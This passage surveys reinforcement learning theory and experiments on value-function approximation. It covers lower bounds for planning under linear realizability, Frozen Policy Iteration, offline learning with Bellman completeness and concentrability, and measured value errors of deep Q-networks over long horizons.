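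Du and colleagues (2020) left this case open. *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* (Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári, 2020) settled it by showing that, even with a simulator, any planner that guarantees a small constant loss can need a number of queries exponential in the smaller of d and H.

Their problem has exponentially many actions with nearly orthogonal features, and the same action is best in every state of a tree. Taking it earns a reward and effectively ends the episode. Other actions earn nothing until the last step. They lead one step deeper into the tree, unless the agent has already used them, in which case they end the episode too. The reward for the best action shrinks by a constant factor with each step deeper. The best action is worth at least 1/4 more than any other at the first step, but all the values are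 exponentially small at the last step.

The planner can find the best action by trying it, but there are too many actions to try them all. It can also use the rewards at the last step, where the other actions give a reward of 1 with a tiny probability and 0 otherwise. These probabilities provide information about the best action because they depend on how closely an action's features align with those of the best one, but measuring them accurately enough takes exponentially many samples.

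The noise is essential, because if rewards, transitions and the starting state are all deterministic, the planner can determine even the smallest value exactly. Each episode then either confirms the current estimates or eliminates one dimension of possible weights. In 2013, Zheng Wen and Benjamin Van Roy used this to build an algorithm that acts suboptimally at most d times, no matter how many episodes it runs.

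A short horizon also helps. Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári show that about H⁵d^(H+1)/δ² queries are enough for a least-squares method to find a policy with a loss of at most δ. This number is polynomial in d if H is fixed, but it is already impractical for d = 100 and H = 5.

Weisz, Szepesvári and György (2021), in *TensorPlan and the Few Actions Lower Bound for Planning in MDPs*, proved that planning remains intractable even when the number of actions is not exponential and grows only like the smaller of d^(1/4) and √H. The number of queries is then exponential in that same quantity, a weaker bound than before. For a fixed number of actions, *TensorPlan*, a planner from *On Query-efficient Planning in MDPs under Linear Realizability* (2021), needs polynomially many queries if V* is linear, and a version of the result covers values that are only nearly linear. For a linear Q*, the few-actions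 paper proves a similar result when transitions are deterministic, but leaves the case of random transitions open.

That paper also shows that if V* and Q* are both exactly linear in every state, and the learner has all the features in advance, polynomially many queries are enough for any number of actions. But if they are linear only in the states the agent can reach, planning can take exponentially many. Accuracy in unreachable states helps because features that fit the values everywhere must reflect where the reachable region ends, which is hard for a planner to discover by itself. In robotics, for example, the reachable region often has a complicated shape, which makes such features much harder to design.

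### Action gaps and simulators

In the 2020 construction, the action gap shrinks exponentially towards the last step. With a constant gap and a simulator, a learner can learn an exactly linear Q* from polynomially many samples. It can start at the last step and estimate the values there to within less than half the gap, which identifies the best action in every last-step state. It can then act optimally at the last step while it estimates values one step earlier. Errors don't build up as it works backwards because its choices at later steps of the episode are exactly right.

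Without a simulator, the suboptimality gap is not enough for efficient learning. In *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap*, Wang, Wang and Kakade built a problem in which every gap is at least 1/16, but an agent that has to start each episode from the beginning needs exponentially many samples. Each action selects a state to move to, and each move has at least a 1/4 chance of ending the episode. The agent can learn which action is best from the rewards and transitions only by taking that action or reaching the last step. With 5,000 features, the problem can have about 10¹⁷ actions, and the agent has less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of reaching step 100. With a simulator, the learner could avoid this difficulty by starting at the last step.

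The late-stage values in the earlier problem were too small to measure, whereas here they are large but the agent almost never observes them. Wang and colleagues show that online learning becomes tractable again under an additional condition, such as a policy's loss being spread fairly evenly over the states it visits.

The table shows the number of samples needed when the values are exactly linear. The number of actions may be exponential in d.

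| What is exactly linear | Further assumption | With a simulator | Without a simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q* | none | exponential | exponential |
| Q* | constant action gap | polynomial | exponential |
| Q* | everything deterministic | polynomial | polynomial |
| Q^π for every policy π | none | polynomial | polynomial |

The last entry comes from a 2023 algorithm by Gellért Weisz and others. It keeps track of all the value functions that are still consistent with the data, and nobody knows how to search that set in a reasonable time.

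### Frozen Policy Iteration

Ke, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Frozen Policy Iteration*, gave the first algorithm for this setting that is efficient in both samples and computing time and needs no simulator. It requires deterministic transitions, but the starting states and rewards can be random. Like Lattimore and colleagues, they assume that the values of all policies are within ζ of a linear function. Adding features can never break this assumption, which is an advantage over Bellman completeness.

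The main obstacle is that data go out of date when the policy changes. A recorded return estimates the value of the policy the agent was following at the time, not the value of the new policy. With a simulator, the learner could go back to the same state-action pair and collect fresh returns. Without one, it may never see the same state twice if the starting states are random and very numerous.

The algorithm keeps a separate dataset for each step of the episode and calls a state-action pair covered if the features in the dataset are enough for an accurate least-squares prediction there. It then repeats the following procedure:

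- In a state where every action is covered, the agent takes the one with the highest estimate. Otherwise it takes an uncovered action.
- After the episode, the agent finds the last step at which it took an uncovered action. It records that pair and the total reward from there on, and discards the rest of the episode.
- Once every action in a state is covered, the agent freezes its choice there. Later data never change it.

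After the recorded pair, the agent passed only through states where its choices are now frozen. Since transitions are deterministic, any later policy that takes the recorded action in the recorded state would follow the same path. The recorded return therefore remains a valid sample for every later policy, and the data stay on-policy even though the policy keeps changing elsewhere. Freezing also stops the policy from switching back and forth between actions in a covered state, as it did in the examples where linear Q-learning never settled.

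Each recorded pair adds information in a direction that the dataset did not yet cover, so the datasets can't grow indefinitely. Once they stop growing, every episode starts from a covered state and the agent's choices there are nearly optimal. For any target loss δ above a constant times √d·Hζ, at most d²H⁴/δ² episodes lose more than δ, up to logarithmic factors. With d = 100, H = 10 and ζ = 0.001, √d·Hζ is 0.1. If the maximum total reward is 10, a target loss of 1 gives a bound of about 10⁸ episodes.

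A second version of the algorithm limits the regret, the total reward lost over all T episodes, to order √(d²H⁶T) + √d·H²Tζ. As T grows, the first term becomes negligible per episode, but the second allows an average loss of up to order √d·H²ζ, which more experience may not remove.

Ke and colleagues tested the first version on two standard balancing tasks, CartPole and InvertedPendulum, with five random seeds each, and it performed better with freezing than without. These are small problems with simple hand-built features, so the experiments mainly show that the algorithm can run and that freezing helps.

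Random transitions remain an open problem for this method. After the agent records a pair, taking the same action again could lead to a state that isn't covered, where the policy may still change. One episode through covered states therefore doesn't guarantee that the recorded return stays valid.

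## Can a finite dataset support a bound that holds everywhere?

Unlike the planners and agents in the last section, an offline learner cannot choose which actions to try. It has only a fixed dataset, such as a hospital's treatment records. It can make its average error over the records small by fitting its estimates to them, but the bounded-error assumption concerns the largest error over all state-action pairs, including those that rarely appear in the records.

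Suppose one state-action pair makes up one in 10,000 data points and its estimated value is wrong by 10, while every other estimate is exact. The root-mean-square error over the data is √(10²/10,000) = 0.1, but the uniform error is 10.

For example, suppose a machine with a single state can either work for a reward of 0.5 or idle for no reward at each step. With γ = 0.99, always working is worth 50, and idling once before returning to work is worth 49.5. The machine idles in only one of 10,000 data points, and the learned estimate is exact for working but 10 too high for idling, at 59.5. The greedy policy therefore idles forever and loses the full 50. Using the root-mean-square error over the data, 0.1, in Singh and Yee's theorem would wrongly limit the loss to 20.

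If the estimate had been 10 too low, the machine would have kept working and lost nothing, because a greedy policy passes over rare actions that look worse than they are. It picks those that look better than they are and then takes them at every step, so a state-action pair that had little weight in the average determines how the policy performs.

Sampling noise alone can produce such overestimates. Suppose the data contain 10,000 tries of an action with an average reward of 0.7, and one try each of 100 other actions that give a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability. About half of the 100 will have an estimated reward of 1, so the greedy choice is almost certain to be an action whose true average reward is only 0.5. Jiang and Xie (2025) point out in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* that this can happen however much data there is on the good action.

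### One pair at a time or all pairs at once

A statistical guarantee usually holds with some probability, which can apply to each estimate separately or to all of them together. Suppose each of 1,000 estimated state-action values is within 0.1 of the truth with probability 95 per cent. On average, 50 of the estimates will be off by more than 0.1, and if the errors are independent, the chance that all 1,000 are within 0.1 is about 5 × 10⁻²³. A greedy policy makes this worse because it chooses the actions with the highest estimates, which are more likely to be too high.

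A guarantee for all state-action pairs at once requires a smaller failure probability for each pair. By the union bound, the chance that at least one estimate fails is at most the sum of the individual chances, so for 1,000 pairs, a failure probability of 0.05/1,000 per pair is enough for 95 per cent confidence that all the estimates are right together. For rewards between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality shows that ln(2/δ)/(2 × 0.1²) samples are enough to estimate a pair's mean reward to within 0.1, where δ is the failure probability for that pair. At 95 per cent confidence, 185 samples are enough for a single pair, and 530 per pair are enough for all 1,000 together, which is less than three times as many per pair.

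The total number of samples is large mainly because every pair needs its own. With 10²⁰ pairs, the requirement rises only to about 2,500 samples per pair, but the total is 2.5 × 10²³.

With function approximation, Jiang and Xie apply the union bound to the functions in the class F instead of to state-action pairs. If the class is Bellman complete, they can use n data points to estimate every function's average squared Bellman residual to within about V²·ln(|F|/δ)/n, where V is the largest possible value and |F| is the number of functions. The guarantee covers all the functions at once, so it also covers whichever one the learner chooses. But for each function, it applies only to an average over the data.

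The average error does limit the error at a single pair, which is at most the root-mean-square error divided by √μ(s, a), where μ(s, a) is the pair's fraction of the data. The rare pair above attains this limit, 0.1/0.01 = 10. A uniform bound derived this way requires n to grow at least in proportion to |S||A|, as it does for a table, because the rarest pair makes up at most 1/(|S||A|) of the data and the limit on its squared error is inversely proportional to that fraction.

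A linear class can do much better, because its values at rare pairs depend on the same few weights as its values at common ones. If the error is a linear function of d features and the data consist of the pairs given by Kiefer and Wolfowitz's theorem, the uniform error is at most √d times the root-mean-square error. With 100 features, a root-mean-square error of 0.01 guarantees a uniform error of at most 0.1, even on pairs that never appear in the data. A finite dataset can therefore support a bound that holds everywhere if the error is linear in the features and the data cover every direction in feature space.

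### Fitted Q-iteration

For more general classes, the theory mostly bounds the performance loss directly, without first bounding the uniform error. The standard algorithm is fitted Q-iteration, which learns from records (s, a, r, s′) of a state, the action taken there, the reward, and the next state.

1. Start with any function f₀ in the class.
2. In round k, compute a target for every record: the reward r plus γ times the highest value that fₖ₋₁ gives to any action in s′.
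3. Find the function in the class with the smallest mean squared distance from the targets, and call it fₖ.
4. After enough rounds, stop and act greedily on the latest function.

The records stay the same while the targets change. Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, describe a deep Q-network as an approximate version of this procedure when it learns from another policy's data and updates its target network slowly.

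Chen and Jiang proved a guarantee for finite classes. Let λ be the target loss as a fraction of the largest possible value, averaged over the starting states. After many rounds, the greedy policy achieves this target with probability at least 1−δ if the number of records is of order

n = C · ln(|F|/δ) / (λ²(1−γ)⁴).

C is the concentrability coefficient, which measures how well the data cover the states and actions that policies can reach. The guarantee also requires Bellman completeness but not convergence, so the estimates may keep oscillating from round to round.

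The formula comes from setting the bound on the accumulated error equal to λV and solving for n. In each round, the regression has a root-mean-square error of order V√(ln(|F|/δ)/n). Moving from the data to the states that a policy visits multiplies this error by at most √C, and accumulation over the rounds multiplies it by the square of the effective horizon.

The number of states does not appear in the formula. Ignoring its unspecified constant, the formula gives 1.7 × 10⁸ records for a million functions, C = 10, γ = 0.9, λ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. At γ = 0.99 it gives 1.7 × 10¹². But a million functions is a small class. A neural network with a million 16-bit parameters can represent up to 2^16,000,000 functions, which raises the logarithm in the formula from 17 to about 11 million. Sharper measures of a network's complexity exist for ordinary regression, but Jiang and Xie explain that they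 are hard to use here because the targets in each round depend on a function learned from the same records.

### How coverage replaces the uniform bound

C is the largest ratio between the probability that the agent is at a state-action pair and the fraction of the data that the pair makes up, taken over all pairs, time steps and policies, including policies that change over time. Whatever policy the agent follows, its mean squared error at any step is therefore at most C times the mean squared error over the data.

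In the idling machine, one policy idles at every step, so C is at least 10,000. The bound on the root-mean-square error under that policy is √10,000 × 0.1 = 10, which equals the actual error. Suppose instead that the rare pair belongs to a larger environment in which no policy can be there with a probability above one in 1,000. If C is 10, the root-mean-square error under any policy is at most 0.32. The uniform error is still 10, but no policy can visit the rare pair often enough for that error to matter much.

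C can be small even when the number of states is very large. Chen and Jiang describe an agent that moves around a grid and sees a camera image generated from its current square. For some mixture of policies, C is at most the number of squares times the number of actions. With 100 squares and four actions, C is at most 400, however many images the camera can produce.

In other environments, no dataset gives a small C. Chen and Jiang use a tree like the one in which Du and colleagues hid a single reward. With two actions and a depth of 50, the tree has about 10¹⁵ end points. Each gives a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability, except for one that gives 1 slightly more often. For each end point, some policy always reaches it, so that end point must make up at least 1/C of the data. These fractions add up to at most 1, so C is at least 10¹⁵.

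Chen and Jiang proved that learning in such trees takes exponentially many samples even if the learner picks the most favourable data distribution. This is true even though realizability and completeness both hold and the logarithm of the number of value functions is only about 35. Poor coverage is therefore sometimes caused by the environment rather than by how the data were collected.

### Why a larger class can be worse

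The regression in round k estimates the Bellman update Tfₖ₋₁. If the function class doesn't contain this update, some error remains no matter how much data there is, which is why the guarantee requires Bellman completeness. When completeness holds only approximately, the bound worsens gradually with the inherent Bellman error, which measures how far an update can be from the class.

In supervised learning, adding functions to a class cannot worsen its best fit, but it can destroy Bellman completeness, as Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's two-state example shows. All rewards are zero, so a class that contains only the zero function contains the true values and is Bellman complete. Adding the function with values 1 and 2 breaks completeness, because its update has the value 2γ in both states and the class contains no such function. Adding all multiples of (1, 2) doesn't restore completeness, and gives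 the class on which repeated fitting diverged. The class becomes complete again only if it grows much further, for instance to all functions on the two states.

*Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this a drawback of the assumption, since one would not expect a single extra function to make learning much harder. In practice, someone whose network fits badly would normally try a larger one, but here the larger network may violate the assumption more. Comparing the two networks on held-out data is also difficult. Jiang and Xie point out that the standard methods can't choose between two candidate value functions, even if one is exactly right, without another function class that contains their Bellman updates.

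Some classes are complete by construction, including tables and linear functions of features in which the rewards and transition probabilities are also linear. Chen and Jiang proved that a class that groups states and gives each group a single value per action is complete exactly when the states in a group have the same rewards and the same probabilities of moving to each other group, so grouping states that have the same optimal values is not enough to guarantee completeness.

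A learner can also get completeness from knowledge of the environment. If it has a list of possible environments that includes the true one, it can compute the optimal value function for each environment and all of these functions' Bellman updates. Chen and Jiang showed that it then needs about as many records as before, with the number of environments in place of |F|.

### Two value functions that no algorithm can tell apart

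Completeness is a much stronger requirement than realizability, so Chen and Jiang asked whether an algorithm could do without it. They conjectured that realizability and a small C are not enough, but could not prove it. The result on lists of environments partly explains why a proof is difficult. A hard problem needs a huge number of possible environments that share very few value functions, since otherwise the learner could work with the list.

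Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) found such a problem and proved the conjecture in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Only the agent's first decision matters. Action 1 leads to a state that gives a known reward at every step. Action 2 leads to a random state in a hidden subset of a very large set of intermediate states. From there the agent moves either to X, which gives a reward of 1 at every step, or to Y, which gives none. No policy can reach the intermediate states outside the subset, which lead to Z or Y. There are two versions of the problem.

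| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of intermediate states in the hidden subset | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance of moving from the subset to X | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance of moving from the other states to Z | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Reward per step at Z | 1/3 | 1 |
| Value of action 1 (γ = 0.99) | 36.8 | 36.8 |
| Value of action 2 (γ = 0.99) | 24.5 | 49.0 |

The learner only has to work out which version it is in. Its data include transitions from all the intermediate states, in equal proportions. In both versions, 1/8 of these lead to X, 3/8 to Z and 1/2 to Y. The reward at Z would identify the version, but the data contain no transitions that start there. The data don't need any, because no policy reaches Z, and C is at most 16 without them.

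The hidden subset doesn't affect the values. In version 1, a state in the subset gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/4 at each step, and a state outside it gives a reward of 1/3 with probability 3/4, so the expected reward is 1/4 in both cases. Two value functions therefore cover every possible subset. Later actions don't affect the values either, so the class contains the values of every policy, not just the optimal one.

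The learner could still find a clue if the same intermediate state appeared twice, for example once as the result of action 2 and once as the start of a transition to X. With 10²⁰ intermediate states and a million records, the chance of a repeat is less than two in a billion. Foster and colleagues proved that the number of samples any algorithm needs grows at least in proportion to the cube root of the number of states. With fewer samples, the algorithm's loss in one of the versions is at least a constant times the effective horizon.

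An agent that could interact with the environment would solve the problem in a few dozen attempts by taking action 2 and counting how often it ended up in X. The offline learner fails because its data mix the states that matter with states no policy can reach, a problem Foster and colleagues call over-coverage.

The class is not Bellman complete. The update of the wrong value function differs between states inside and outside the subset, so a helper class would need a separate function for every possible subset. The logarithm of its size would be about 0.7 times the number of intermediate states, so Chen and Jiang's guarantee would also grow with the number of states.

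Data collected by running real policies never include unreachable states, so Foster and colleagues also proved a version for data from a mixture of policies. In this version, the number of samples needed is either polynomial in the number of states or exponential in C or the effective horizon. The data are weighted toward states that are reachable but rarely matter.

Earlier hardness results left the conjecture open because their data had poorer coverage. *Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives environments where learning takes exponentially many samples even though every policy's values are linear in the features. But Foster and colleagues point out that no dataset has a small C in those environments, so poor coverage could explain why learning is hard. The earlier environments were also deterministic, and realizability and a small C are sufficient when transitions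 are deterministic.

### Realizability can be enough with stronger coverage

A year before that proof, Xie and Jiang (2020) showed in *Batch Value-function Approximation with Only Realizability* that a learner does not need completeness if the data satisfy a stricter condition. Every action must make up at least a fraction 1/C_A of the data in each state. Whenever an action in any state, even an unreachable one, leads to a state s′ with probability p, s′ must make up at least p/C_S of the data. In the problem above, the condition fails only because the data leave out Z, and a single record from Z would show which version of the problem the learner is in.

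Their algorithm compares candidate value functions in pairs. It rounds the values of both functions and groups state-action pairs that have the same rounded values under both. Assigning one value to each group is a form of averaging, so a Bellman update followed by this step is a contraction. If one of the two functions is Q*, it is the only function that the combined step leaves unchanged, apart from rounding and sampling errors. The algorithm scores each function by how much the combined step changes it, and keeps the function whose largest score across all pairings is lowest. This selects against bad functions because they score high when paired with Q*, while Q* scores low in every pairing.

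With C = C_A · C_S, the loss is at most

(4 + 8√C) · ζ/(1−γ)² + λV,

where ζ is the representation error, and the number of records is of order C² ln(|F|/δ)/(λ⁴(1−γ)⁸), ignoring logarithmic factors. With the same million functions, C = 10, γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.1, that is about 1.7 × 10¹⁵, compared with 1.7 × 10⁸ for a complete class. The factor in front of ζ is about 2,900, so if values go up to 10, the bound is uninformative once ζ exceeds about 0.003.

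The coverage condition also excludes many environments. If transitions are deterministic, each state that any action leads to must make up at least 1/C_S of the data, so there can be at most C_S such states. The algorithm also compares all pairs of functions, so it is too slow for training a large network. It is better suited to choosing among a few already trained networks, which standard methods cannot do.

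### Covering only the best policy

Concentrability requires data on everything any policy might do. Real datasets are rarely so varied, and much recent work assumes only that they cover a good policy. Pessimistic methods, which lower their value estimates for poorly covered actions, can work with such data under suitable assumptions about the function class.

For classes that model Q*, completeness is not enough. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (Liu, Snyder and Wei, 2026) gives a problem with four possible value functions in which realizability and completeness both hold and the data cover the optimal policy well. At the start, one of two actions has an average reward that is higher by a small amount Δ. That action leads through a large set of intermediate states to a state where an action well represented in the data gives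 a reward of 1. The other leads to a state where a reward of 1 is also available, but only from one of two actions, neither of which appears in the data.

The four value functions differ by at most Δ on every pair in the data, so whichever one the learner picks has a tiny average error there, but its error on actions outside the data may be large. To be safe, the learner must find out which first action leads to the place the data covers. It can measure the tiny difference in reward, which takes on the order of 1/Δ² samples, or wait for an intermediate state to appear twice, which takes on the order of the square root of the number of states in samples.

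Liu and colleagues conclude that estimating values and choosing a safe policy are separate difficulties. They also show that an extra condition, such as a large enough action gap, makes efficient learning possible again.

### What researchers regard as settled

Jiang and Xie consider the original conjecture settled. Realizability and ordinary concentrability together are not enough, although Xie and Jiang's algorithm shows that stronger coverage can compensate for the lack of completeness. Steier considers coverage the limiting factor in offline learning and writes that if C is infinite, reliably improving a policy is impossible without further assumptions.

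It is less settled how much the form of the data matters. The negative results for separate transitions all leave open whether complete trajectories would help. *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL* (2025) shows that with trajectories a policy can be evaluated efficiently if C is small and the values of every policy are linear in the features. The class need not be Bellman complete in the original environment, but it is in a slightly modified version. Trajectories are not enough in general, because a version of the lower bound of Liu and colleagues applies to them, and the number needed can be exponential in the length of the task. *A Tutorial* (2025) lists a case that nobody had yet analysed, in which the class contains the values of every policy but the data come from a policy and cover only one good policy. Its author suspects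 that these conditions are sufficient.

Other work avoids assuming completeness by accepting a weaker guarantee. *Error-Guided Bellman Calibration for Semi-Offline Value Estimation* (Morimura, 2026) starts from an existing value estimate for a fixed policy and a small sample collected by running that policy. The method uses the sample to predict where the estimate is wrong, groups states with similar predicted errors, and corrects each group using the large offline dataset. It reduced the error in a synthetic problem, a customer-management simulator and three control tasks. Its guarantee bounds an average error, and the correction does not remove variation in the error within a group.

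## How large are the errors of trained value networks, and can a bound be checked?

The guarantees so far for neural networks rest on conditions that usually cannot be checked, so researchers have to estimate ε from experiments. Because Q* is usually unknown, they use small problems whose optimal values can be computed, estimate a fixed policy's values from many test runs, or look for value estimates that no policy could achieve.

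### Deep Q-networks on Atari games

Van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (*Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, 2018) trained deep Q-networks on 57 Atari games to find out how often they diverge. They ran each of 336 combinations of settings three times on every game. They clipped rewards to between −1 and 1 and used γ = 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100 in absolute value. An estimate of 1,000 therefore has an error of at least 900, whatever Q* is.

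No run produced the unbounded growth seen in the linear counterexamples, but with the ordinary Q-learning target, estimates passed 100 in 61 per cent of runs. They often rose above a million and then fell back below 100. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's two-state example behaves similarly if the agent has a second parameter u, so that its estimates are θ(1+u) and θ(2+u). The estimates grow at first, but then u adjusts and both converge to the correct value of zero.

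Some settings made unrealistic estimates much more common:

| Setting | Share of Q-learning runs with estimates above 100 |
|---|---|
| One-step targets | 94% |
| Ten-step targets | 21% |
| Small networks | 53% |
| Larger networks | 67% |
| Uniform sampling of past experience | 52% |
| Strong preference for experiences with large errors | 77% |

A ten-step target adds up ten observed rewards before it uses an estimate, so the agent bootstraps less. Sampling experiences with large errors more often makes the data more off-policy. Both results fit the theory of the deadly triad. The effect of network size surprised the researchers, who had expected larger networks to be more stable. The larger networks still got the best scores.

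Runs with unrealistic estimates generally played worse, but some with estimates around 1,000 played reasonably well. Van Hasselt and colleagues explain that these networks probably still ranked the actions in roughly the right order. An estimate below 100 may also be badly wrong, because realistically achievable returns are usually far lower. The experiment therefore shows that large errors were common, but it can't show that any network was accurate.

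### Why the highest estimate is too high

Part of the problem is the maximum in Q-learning's target. Suppose a state has ten equally good actions, and the errors in their estimated values are independent and uniform between −ε and ε. Each estimate is correct on average, but the highest of them is not. Ten random points divide the interval from −ε to ε into eleven pieces with an average length of 2ε/11. The highest point is one such piece below the top of the interval, so on average the highest estimate is too high by

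ε − 2ε/11 = 9ε/11.

With n actions the excess is ε(n−1)/(n+1). This is a third of ε for two actions and approaches ε as n grows.

Bootstrapping compounds the excess. Suppose all ten actions lead back to the same state, and each round of learning adds fresh errors of this kind, between −η and η. Once the average excess b has settled, it satisfies b = γb + 9η/11, so

b = 9η/(11(1−γ)).

At γ = 0.99 this is about 82η, compared with 100η if an adversary chose the errors. Zero-mean random errors can therefore inflate the estimates almost as much as worst-case errors. The agent loses nothing in this example because all its actions are equally good. In a larger problem, the overestimate differs between states and can make a bad state look better than a good one.

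Double Q-learning, which Hado van Hasselt introduced in 2010, chooses the action with one set of estimates and takes its value from another. If the two sets have independent errors, the value of the chosen action is correct on average, and the excess in the example disappears. The version for deep Q-networks chooses the action with the current network and takes its value from the target network. The errors of these two networks are not independent, because the target network is an older copy of the current one.

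One variant in the Atari experiments separated two possible benefits, reducing overestimation and holding the target still. The target network chose the action and the current network supplied its value, which reduces overestimation but lets the target move with every update. Estimates passed 100 in 33 per cent of these runs, down from 61 per cent. In the usual version, where the target network supplies the value and so also holds the target still, the share was about 10 per cent.

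### Fitting, sampling and moving targets

The Atari experiments could not measure the distance to Q*. In *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms* (2019), Fu, Kumar and colleagues measured it on eight small problems, including grid worlds and a pendulum with a finite number of positions. They started with a version of fitted Q-iteration that uses the true transition probabilities and updates every state-action pair in each round, so it has no sampling error. They then added the other sources of error one at a time.

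For each network size, they compared the uniform error of a network fitted directly to Q* with that of a network trained over many rounds of learning. With small networks, learning often ended much further from Q* than the direct fit did, as in the skipper example with additive estimates. With large networks, function approximation was not a major source of error, because a large network can match almost any target and so each round comes close to an exact Bellman update. Only 0.9 per cent of the runs with function approximation diverged.

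Sampling error was more harmful. To isolate it, the researchers recorded the sequence of estimates from one training run and repeated each fit with different amounts of data. More data reduced the error on the states the policy visited, and too many training steps per sample made the networks overfit. Large networks still achieved higher reward than small ones, because the small networks' bias did more harm than the large networks' overfitting.

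Moving targets mattered less than many researchers had thought. Fu and colleagues slowed the targets by replacing TQ with αTQ + (1−α)Q. Each round then shrinks the error by a factor of 1−α+αγ instead of γ. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, that factor is 0.999 instead of 0.99. Only the two smallest networks did better with slow targets, and the gain was slight. This is compatible with the benefit of target networks on Atari games, because the target in these experiments already stayed fixed during each fit.

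Training on a wide range of state-action pairs led to higher reward than training on the current policy's data, even when the mix of data changed a lot between rounds.

The researchers also tried to bring the training objective closer to the uniform error. If an adversary can put all the weight on the pair with the largest error, minimizing the weighted average means minimizing the maximum. Neural networks are hard to train this way from samples, so the researchers restricted how far the adversary could shift the weights. When trained on past experience, the restricted version did about as well as the existing method of favouring experiences with large errors.

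### Errors over long horizons

In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) studied how errors grow with the length of the task. They trained deep Q-networks on a combination lock with H states in a row. In each state, one of two actions moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. Every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the end, so the optimal values are easy to calculate. The training data covered all states and actions equally, so poor coverage could not explain the errors.

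On locks with 256 to 4,096 states, networks trained on one-step and 64-step targets had similar temporal-difference errors, meaning that they fitted their training targets about equally well. But the one-step networks had much larger errors relative to Q*, and these errors grew with distance from the end of the lock. Larger networks, lower learning rates and slower target updates helped little or not at all.

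A good fit to the targets can hide a large value error because residuals add up. Xu, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning*, show that on a chain without discounting, the error at any state is exactly the sum of the Bellman residuals from there to the end. If the residuals have an average of zero, a mean square of L and little correlation, the typical error at the start of a chain of H steps is

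√(H·L).

With H = 4,096 and residuals of typical size 0.1, this is 6.4. If all the residuals were 0.1 with the same sign, the error would be 410.

In their combination-lock experiment with error-free data, the value error of one-step learning grew about a thousandfold between H = 512 and H = 4,096. With L constant, the square-root formula predicts less than a threefold increase, so the residuals must also have grown or become more similar in sign.

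Multi-step targets reduce the number of estimates in the chain, but they include the consequences of the agent's later actions in the data. If one of those actions was a mistake, the target is too low. Xu and colleagues replaced 0.2 per cent of the follow-up actions with wrong ones, which put at least one mistake in 12 per cent of the 64-step sequences. This was enough to make 64-step learning diverge.

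Their own method extends a target past a recorded action only if the network rates that action at least as highly as the best of several alternatives. Its error was lower than that of one-step and 64-step learning at every horizon. On six groups of simulated robot tasks, it succeeded 74 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for the best conventional one-step or multi-step method. About 77 per cent of its targets still used only one step, so the benefit came from choosing which targets to extend. The method relies on the network's ranking of the actions, which may be wrong.

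Other researchers shorten the chain in different ways. *Chunk-Guided Q-Learning* (2026) analyses networks that evaluate a sequence of h actions as one decision. This reduces the factor by which errors accumulate from 1/(1−γ) to 1/(1−γʰ). For eight actions at γ = 0.99, the factor falls from 100 to about 13. *Long-Horizon Q-Learning* (2026) penalizes estimates that violate known inequalities between values many steps apart, but these penalties introduce a bias when the environment is random.

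According to *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), shortening the horizon by learning from fixed-length segments can also discard the information needed to tell good policies from bad ones, even with unlimited data and no randomness.

Park and colleagues also tested four standard offline methods on four difficult simulated robot tasks, with up to a billion recorded transitions. All four methods failed on the hardest task, which involves moving eight cubes. A network with 591 million parameters, 35 times the original size, still did not solve every task. Multi-step targets and policies that set intermediate goals helped considerably, but no method mastered all four tasks.

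These results are success rates, so they give only indirect evidence about value errors. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) explains that optimal values are unavailable for such benchmarks, and that the error in any substitute grows with the horizon. It therefore measures accumulated error in a simple environment with known distances. Multi-step targets reduced the error there too, as did learning short distances before the longer ones that depend on them.

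### Scaling and loss of plasticity

*Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably* (2025) uses small experiments to predict how value-based methods behave with more data and computing, though its networks are relatively small. In *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025) study how to divide a computing budget between a larger network and more updates per data point. Both papers are about getting more performance from the available resources. A predictable improvement in performance does not bound ε, and on Atari games the larger networks had better scores but also more impossible estimates.

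Neural networks in reinforcement learning often become worse at adapting to new information as they train, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Value learning is especially vulnerable because the network has to fit a new target in every round. If the network gets worse at this, the optimisation part of the per-round error η grows.

Suppose γ = 0.99 and η is 0.01 for a long time, then rises to 0.1. Before the rise, the bound on the final error is 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1. It is about 6.7 after 100 rounds at the higher η, and it eventually approaches 10. Measuring η early in training therefore gives no guarantee for the finished network.

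Researchers disagree about how well they understand the cause of plasticity loss. *AltNet* (2025) calls it unknown and measures plasticity indirectly, through the agent's performance. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) proposes two causal mechanisms and a remedy that reweights the training samples. Six months later, Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) still wrote in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* that many measurements correlate with the problem but nobody had clearly identified its causes. In their experiments with a policy gradient method, the amount of randomness in the policy had a significant effect. Another remedy keeps several networks and periodically resets one of them, so that the agent always has a network that can still learn.

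### A certificate from the Bellman residual

There is a way to bound ε without knowing Q*. Let B be the largest Bellman residual of the estimate Q̂, so that B = ‖Q̂ − TQ̂‖. Since T leaves Q* unchanged and shrinks distances by a factor of at least γ,

‖Q̂ − Q*‖ ≤ ‖Q̂ − TQ̂‖ + ‖TQ̂ − TQ*‖ ≤ B + γ‖Q̂ − Q*‖.

Moving the last term to the left gives

ε ≤ B/(1−γ).

The skipper's additive estimates, whose largest residual is 0.219, attain this bound exactly.

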